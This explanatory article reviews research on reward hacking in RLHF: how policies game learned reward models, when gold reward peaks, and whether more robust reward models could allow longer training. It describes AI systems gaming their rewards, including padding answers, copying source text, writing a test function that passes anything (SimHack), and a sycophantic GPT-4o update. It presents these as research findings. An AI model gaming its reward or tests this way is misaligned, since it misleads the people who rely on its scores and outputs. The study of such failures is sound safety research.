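# Can more robust reward models allow longer RLHF training before the model games them?

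## How RLHF works and why its training runs are stopped early

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but can't write down as a rule, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary fair. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Because people cannot rate the millions of answers that a training run produces, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate human judgements. They then train the language model to earn high scores from it.

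At first, the reward model's scores and the quality of the answers rise together. If training goes on long enough, though, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Developers therefore stop training early, and may lose the benefits of further training. A reward model that was harder to exploit might let them train for longer.

### Learning a score from comparisons

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because it has trained on good answers written by people. Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their running example, taken from a dataset of such comparisons called PRISM, someone asked two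 models who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred its answer.

The winning answer in this pair was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the data don't record which of these qualities made it win. The reward model has to infer that from many thousands of noisy pairs. In the OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a sample of these comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

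To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The reward model trains by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\;\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

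Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the answer the rater rejected. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ of the score difference is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If both answers have the same score, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is two points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

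The reward model is normally a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The loss is also an average over the answers in $D$, so it doesn't directly constrain the score of an answer unlike any of them.

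### Training against the score

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. Its objective is to earn a high average score without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the policy, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the answers are sampled from it. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before RLHF began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the starting model would seldom have produced. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this distance is penalized, and the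 whole second term is called the KL penalty.

Training runs in a loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm, commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in its own training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI study, also give the exact solution of the penalised objective:

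$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is the starting model with each answer's probability reweighted by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so a scoring error can greatly change how likely an answer is. One value of $\beta$ in that study was 0.1, on a scale where the scores of the starting model's answers had a variance of one. If the starting model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, and the reward model overrates one of them by one point, the optimal policy is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to give the overrated answer as the other.

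RLHF works partly because real runs stop well short of the optimum. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the policy and the optimum after two million sampled answers, and more training largely closed it. Longer training therefore moves the policy closer to the point where small errors in the score determine which answers rank highest.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and gaming

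The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The gold reward is the standard an experiment treats as true quality. Human raters can supply the gold reward, but they are slow and expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed reward model instead. Other experiments use a strong judge model.

Gaming means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the gold reward, or that lower it. Many papers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation, though some define overoptimisation more narrowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, uses the term for the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. On the broader definition, gaming can begin well before quality falls, because a policy can learn to explain things better and to pad its explanations at the same time.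 Gold reward peaks at the turning point, when the damage from gaming begins to outweigh the gains from real improvement.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer legal questions, and tested it before and after on 320 questions that were not in the training data. The proxy reward rose during training, and the answers grew by an average of 86 words and filled up with citations and legal jargon. But the trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

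Reward models learned from human preferences can similarly favour longer text. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the improved versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy trained against that reward model can raise its score by writing longer summaries.

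The policy can game the reward model without any intent to deceive. It produces varied answers, some of which score well for a bad reason, and the update, which has no access to the reason, makes answers of that kind more common. Training still acts like an adversary, because it amounts to a long search for inputs on which the reward model is wrong. That search is large compared with the human data. In their main runs, Ziegler and colleagues scored two million answers with reward models trained on at most 60,000 human judgements.

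Lambert distinguishes gaming the reward model from ordinary overfitting. An overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. A policy that games its reward model may score very well even on new prompts, because the fault is in the reward model's scoring. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

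Some gaming also exploits the judgement of the people who label the training data. The summariser that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% in its summaries of news articles, whole from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copied text, as a quick way to confirm accuracy. A reward model that imitated those labellers perfectly would have rewarded copying too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the gap between what is good and what people rate well among the limits that RLHF cannot remove. A more robust reward model can reduce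 only the errors that it adds to those of its raters.

### Why developers stop

Researchers have worried about long runs for about as long as RLHF has been used on language models. To find out how far one could optimise against a reward model before its evaluations became useless, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with their preferences. Given a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, one over-optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

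Recent runs show the same pattern, including some that replace the learned reward model with a checklist of criteria. In one medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising, to 72%. *EvalStop* (2026), which is about scheduling jobs on shared training hardware, presents a representative RLHF run whose score on an outside benchmark peaks about 55% of the way through the planned training. Computation after that point is wasted, so the paper proposes tracking an outside measure of quality and ending the job when it declines.

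Stopping at the right moment requires a measure other than the proxy reward, which doesn't show when the model has started gaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

Early stopping takes little effort and limits the damage, but any useful learning it cuts off is hard to see because the gold reward reflects only the net effect of training. When the gold reward starts to fall, the policy may still be learning useful things, with gaming outweighing those gains. If so, a reward model that held up for longer would let the useful learning continue. But the policy may by then have learned most of what it could from the reward model, in which case delaying the gaming would help little.

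### What a better reward model would have to do

An experiment could test this by replacing the reward model with one that is harder to exploit, while keeping the policy, prompts and training algorithm the same. It would measure how much further training goes before gold reward peaks and how much higher the peak is. Both measurements are needed because a reward model with a weak signal could delay the peak simply by slowing training, without raising it.

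The answer may well be different for a somewhat longer run than for an indefinite one. Removing the few errors that the policy would otherwise find first may be enough to double the length of a run, and a developer might be quite content with that. An indefinite run needs a reward model with no harmful error anywhere that the policy can reach, however long it searches. Lambert, in an earlier web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF, because the reward is itself a learned model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion about a wider class of methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It concluded that where developers use helper models to train or check another system, the helpers will be vulnerable and the system is likely to exploit them, and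 it rated the risk for RLHF as high. Both claims weigh against an indefinite run, but neither source gives a figure for how much extra training a better reward model could allow.

A reward model that is more accurate in the usual sense does not necessarily allow longer training. Developers measure accuracy by how often the model ranks a pair of answers as people do, using pairs from ordinary models. Robustness means that the ranking stays correct on answers that an optimiser has searched out. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is poor but has a quirk that earns it a hugely inflated score, and that the reward model ranks all other answers perfectly. It will be right on about 99.8% of random pairs. But if it is used to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers, a simple form of optimisation known as best-of-n, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes a quirky answer, which then wins.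 With 5,000 samples, the chance is over 99%.

A reward model that scores every answer exactly five points too high still ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of search will do any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example of this kind to argue that an imperfect proxy does not by itself make a run fail. The outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

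This makes the usual accuracy figures for reward models hard to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised their reward models' accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. On news summaries, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). That left little room for improvement on this test, but the test contained only summaries that nobody had optimised against that reward model.

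## How the turning point is measured

Researchers have to score the policy's answers at many points in a run to find where gold reward peaks, and repeat this across many runs to learn what moves the peak. Because this requires so many scores, most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a second reward model in place of human raters.

### A reward model in place of people

The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI paper. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT as the "gold" model, whose scores were treated as the truth. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to the same prompts from a language model and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters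 on the rest. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The researchers shifted and scaled the scores so that the gold rewards of the starting policy's answers had a mean of zero and a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that an answer scored one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

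Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design to test a defence, explains that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

The design is cheap, but its labels contain no noise, whereas real raters often disagree. The gold model also has faults, and if a proxy shares one of them, a policy that exploits it will seem to be improving. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their gold model had learned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, and it was right about 79% of the time on new pairs. In one run, 94% of the policy's stories at its gold peak began with the same line, so human readers might well have put the peak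 earlier.

### Two fitted curves

The OpenAI researchers plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of KL distance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic study from earlier that year, had found that reward rises roughly in a straight line with $d$ for much of training. Plotted this way, the gold reward in the OpenAI experiments followed two simple formulas, one for each method of optimisation:

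$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much gold reward the policy gains as it starts to move, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the curve then bends downwards. Both depend on the reward model, and they take different values for the two methods. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty, for which the literature uses the same letter.)

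The researchers found these formulas by trying various shapes, so the fit alone is weak evidence for them. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The KL distance of best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so this extended the range from about 6 to about 10. The RL formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

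Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for RL it is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, so the peaks are at:

$$d^{*}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad\qquad d^{*}_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gold reward at the peak is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ for best-of-n and $\beta d^{*}$ for RL. As a hypothetical example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and a better reward model cuts $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.32.

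| | β = 0.40 | β = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| RL: KL distance at the peak | 20 | 70 |
| RL: gold reward at the peak | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| Best-of-n: KL distance at the peak | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| Best-of-n: gold reward at the peak | 0.63 | 0.78 |

For best-of-n, the improvement raises the ideal number of samples from about 12 to about 30. For RL, the KL distance at the peak more than triples, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. If the RL formula is right, modest gains in robustness can allow much more optimisation.

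The gain in training steps is smaller than the gain in KL distance. The OpenAI researchers found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In the example, $d$ at the peak rises from 4.5 to 8.4, which means about 87% more steps. If the developer switched to the better reward model but still stopped at the old peak, gold reward would already be 2.33. That switch alone gives about 60% of the improvement, and training for longer adds the rest.

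The exponential also makes forecasts sensitive to small errors in $\beta$. If the true $\beta$ were 5% above or below 0.32, the peak would be at a KL distance of 52 or 97 instead of 70. The formula itself is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts on summaries as the gold standard, the paper found the same rise and fall, and the RL formula fitted it well. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape that the OpenAI team used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. With the quadratic, cutting $\beta$ by a fifth increases the $d$ at the peak by only 25%. The OpenAI researchers preferred the logarithm for PPO partly because at least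 one close alternative extrapolated much worse. Both shapes imply that a better reward model delays the peak, but the predicted delay differs greatly between them.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the peak and raised it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy reward model. In the RL runs, $\alpha$ stayed almost constant as the proxy grew, while $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. The worked example shows this kind of change by varying only $\beta$.

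Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data also improved gold reward and reduced gaming. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The extra data had to be new. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 was much better. The researchers found no clean formula for the effect of data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the experiment mainly rules out faster growth. The accompanying theory suggests that the KL distance worth allowing also grows only with the logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most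 about 2.3 more units. That figure doesn't carry over directly to RL, which uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, and the experiments reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy. Even so, the result suggests that lengthening a run substantially would take far more of the same data.

The OpenAI team also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, even if one reached that loss through size and the other through more data, and found weak evidence for this. If this held generally, developers could predict the turning point from held-out loss. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it.

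The evidence conflicts on whether more capable policies exploit a reward model's faults sooner. In the OpenAI experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their gold peaks at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. The team tested only those two sizes. Raychev and colleagues tested four, all against a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two stories. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of a window of about 460 steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. With a judge of the same size that gave only its verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and showed no such early decline. A reward model that holds up through a long run with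 one policy may therefore fail in an equally long run with a stronger one, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell when this happens.

When the OpenAI team varied the strength of the KL penalty, gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance on the same curve, so it worked much like early stopping. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The team warned that this might depend on their training settings. Bai and colleagues used a very small penalty and thought it might be unnecessary.

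Too much restraint can also keep a policy from reaching its best point. Raychev and colleagues varied the setting that ties the policy to its starting model, in an online version of DPO where a judge ranks fresh pairs of answers. Lowering that setting from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122 on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. Those runs were fairly short, and much longer ones might have favoured more restraint.

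### Four meanings of "longer"

When researchers say that a reward model allows longer training, they may mean that gold reward peaks after more steps, peaks at a greater KL distance, reaches a higher peak, or falls more gently after the peak. In the RL formula, a lower $\beta$ produces all four effects. In real runs, some can occur without the others.

The number of steps is the easiest measure to report, but it is also the easiest to inflate. Suppose the policy in the worked example, with $\beta$ at 0.40, moves 0.01 in $d$ at each step. Its gold reward peaks after about 450 steps. If the developer halves the policy's speed, the peak comes after about 900 steps, but the KL distance and the gold reward of 1.79 are the same, so the longer run doesn't produce a better model.

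A reward model can cause this kind of slowdown even when it ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the slowdown to low reward variance, which means that the answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt get similar scores. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so when the scores are nearly the same, each update changes the policy very little. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time in the bound ten times as long.

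In one experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models. Five were ordinary proxies, which correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the starting policy's answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order, so its ranking was perfect but its variance was low. They put all the models on a common scale to keep the comparison fair. Gold reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training on one of the proxies raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

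The advantage shifted with longer training, as gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. The best reward model for a short run may therefore be a poor choice for a long one, and vice versa. An experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps could easily make the wrong one look better.

Measuring KL distance as well as training steps would show whether a reward model merely slows the policy down, but KL distance has weaknesses too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases KL distance without any optimisation. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL distance. The measure is useful for comparing runs that use the same training method, but misleading for comparing different methods.

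Peak height is the measure closest to what a developer wants, provided the developer can stop training there. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy against a reasoning judge they had fine-tuned for the task, and another against the same model without that fine-tuning. The policy trained against the fine-tuned judge reached the higher peak, at 803 Elo, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. Which judge looks better therefore depends on whether the first run is stopped at its peak or both runs are left to finish.

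How quickly gold reward declines after its peak matters most when nobody is measuring it during the run. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, gold reward averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, about a tenth below its peak. In a science run from the same study, it averaged 50.4%, a quarter below its peak of 67.5%. The RL formula gives a rough estimate of how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. A run that is 50% too long loses about 11% of the peak gain, and one that is twice as long as it should be loses 39%. A run that stops halfway to the peak still gets about 85% of the gain, so it is safer to stop too early than too late.

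### Checking without a gold model

Real projects have no gold model, only a limited set of human comparisons. Bai and colleagues used these for an early check by splitting them into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers during training. With reward models of 52 billion parameters, the two sets of scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the other, which suggested that the policy had begun to exploit the training reward model.

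The researchers repeated this with reward models and policies ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the largest reward model.

The scores separate when gaming starts, not at the turning point, and the second reward model's score may keep rising for some time afterwards. The test also misses any error that the two reward models share. Because both learned from the same group of raters, both may overvalue long or confident answers, and a policy that exploited this would raise both scores. Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive for this reason. They wrote that a more rigorous method is to have people compare versions of the policy saved at different stages. When they did this for one set of runs, they found that the policies had improved a lot, but not in line with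 the reward models' predictions.

### How much run length varies anyway

Even with a perfect measure, the turning point would differ from run to run. Most studies of reward models train too few policies to show by how much. The largest set of repeated runs is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes in the tests. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function. A policy could get full reward by writing its own version that passed anything. In the remaining runs, the policy could memorise the example answers in the prompt.

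The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers used the loophole. Onset varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for one ordering of the prompts. So if an experimenter trained five policies with a new defence and five without, the median onsets of the two groups could easily differ by a quarter even if the defence did nothing. Comparing single runs would be even less reliable.

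Settings unrelated to the reward also affected when hacking began. Sampling more answers per prompt could make it start earlier, probably because the policy had more chances to find the loophole. Starting with the easy problems could also make it start earlier. Hacking did not always take over sooner in the policy that used the loophole more often before training.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator of these dynamics, fitted it to ten runs of a small model, and used it to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real runs with the reward and the loophole unchanged, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. The comparison somewhat favors the new orderings, since the ordinary ones included some that would be expected to speed up hacking, such as easy problems first. The longer runs also brought little extra quality. The share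 of problems that the policy solved honestly before the onset was only 4.7% higher, in relative terms, than with the ordinary orderings.

Unlike the errors of a reward model that has learned from human preferences, a planted loophole is there from the start and always worth the same, and a detector can spot its use. The step at which half the answers exploit it may also differ from the step at which quality peaks. Still, there is no obvious reason why runs against learned reward models should be less sensitive to chance or to the order of the prompts. To support a claim that a defence lengthens training, such as the threefold figure reported for the adversarial training method Adv-RM, researchers need to compare runs with and without the defence, using the same prompts, prompt order, learning rate and number of answers per prompt, and repeat both with several seeds.

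## Which reward errors end a run, according to theory

An experiment finds the point where further training starts to make the policy worse, but only for one reward model and one policy. Mathematical results cover whole classes of reward models, though their assumptions only roughly match real training. These results help distinguish the reward errors that a long run can tolerate from those that eventually ruin it.

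The exact solution of the penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, gives a simple test. Lowering $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, little by little produces a series of policies like those of an idealised training run. Let $U$ be the proxy reward, $V$ the gold reward, and $\lambda = 1/\beta$ the amount of optimisation. Then, for any one prompt:

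$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(U, V)$$

The covariance is positive when higher-scoring answers tend to be better. Gold reward therefore rises until this stops being true of the policy's current answers. Accuracy on pairs of answers from ordinary models measures something similar, but only for the start of the run.

The covariance can change sign more than once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified four possible curves for methods that select among sampled answers: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

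### Errors among the top-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much damage a misranking does at each quality level. They measured gold reward as an answer's percentile among the starting policy's answers, so it runs evenly from 0 to 1. They then assumed that the proxy reward is a function $f$ of the gold reward, which may shuffle the percentiles but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The optimal policy's average gold reward is then:

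$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds}$$

Here $u$ is a proxy score, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true percentile of the answers that receive it, and $w(u)$ is the weight on that score. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high scores far more weight than low ones. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half less than 1%. The KL distance depends only on $\beta$, so the policy moves just as far when the ranking is wrong as when it is right.

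As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to $u = 1$, and gold reward approaches $f^{-1}(1)$, the true percentile of the top-scoring answer. Suppose the reward model ranks the best fraction $c$ of answers in reverse. The top score then goes to the worst answer in that group, and gold reward tends to $1 - c$. If the reward model instead reverses the worst fraction $c$, the best answer still has the top score, and gold reward tends to 1. The formula gives these values along the way:

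| KL distance | Correct ranking | Best tenth reversed | Worst nine-tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 65.7% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| 1.3 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 64.2% |
| 2.3 | 96.3% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| 3.6 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The reward model that misranks only a tenth of answers is much better for a short run, but the policy's gold reward peaks and then declines. The reward model that misranks nine-tenths makes the policy worse at first but suits an indefinite run.

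When the misranked share $c$ is small, the peak comes at a KL distance of about $\ln(1/c)$. Cutting $c$ from 10% to 1% therefore moves the peak from about 2.3 to 4.6, and each further tenfold cut adds another 2.3. The run can continue indefinitely only if all the errors at the top are removed.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly. In their calculations, ranking the top 40% correctly was enough for near-optimal results, however the model ranked the rest. They then designed rubric rewards around this idea, and in their experiments these rewards delayed the decline in quality.

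The model's main weakness is its assumption that answers of equal quality receive equal scores. It cannot represent a garbled answer that scores far above other garbled answers, the kind of error a long search tends to find. This is also why the decline in the table is so mild. After unlimited optimisation against a reward model that reverses the best tenth, the policy still gives answers at the 90th percentile. If one kind of terrible answer had the highest score, gold reward would fall to that answer's level, even if the reward model ranked everything else perfectly.

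### Errors that can be enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) do allow for such answers. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

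When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a huge proxy reward while staying very close to the starting policy. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy that gives answers with errors above 1,000 once in every 100 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward at a KL distance of about 0.15. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, at a KL distance of only about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are unchanged, so its gold reward barely improves unless gold reward is heavy-tailed too. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same two policies would each have a KL distance of about 10.

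Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, one answer in a billion from the starting policy has an error above 1,000, so a run that scored two million answers from that policy would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. They thought it more likely that training would increase both reward and KL distance.

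Light-tailed errors can be harmless however long the run is, if they are independent of the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a gold reward with no upper limit grows indefinitely as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. For example, if gold reward and error are normally distributed with equal variance, optimisation raises both equally, so half of any gain in proxy reward is real improvement. The policy improves more slowly than it would under a perfect reward model, but it never gets worse.

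Independence is a strong requirement. The paper gives an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet even unlimited optimisation brings only a limited gain. Gold reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other answers perfectly. A score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from an ordinary answer with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As the policy concentrates on ever higher scores, the lucky answers crowd out the excellent ones, and average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the start. (The paper puts the limit at zero, but among the ordinary answers, high scores still favour the better ones.)

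To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that output the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL distance of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points, so that policy would not be an example of catastrophic Goodhart.

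This evidence covers two reward models that are now old, and the search reached only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. It also doesn't explain the declines that OpenAI measured, because light-tailed, independent errors should never produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, since the features that raise a score undeservedly may also make an answer worse. If so, limiting the size of extreme scores would not remove the turning point.

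A different penalty can limit the damage from heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making any answer much more likely. They proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a family of heavy tails that excludes power laws such as $1/x^3$. To test the method, they had to make the scores heavy-tailed artificially, because scores from open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The guarantee makes training safer only while the policy stays within the divergence limit, so it doesn't justify unlimited training.

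### Errors that the training data hide

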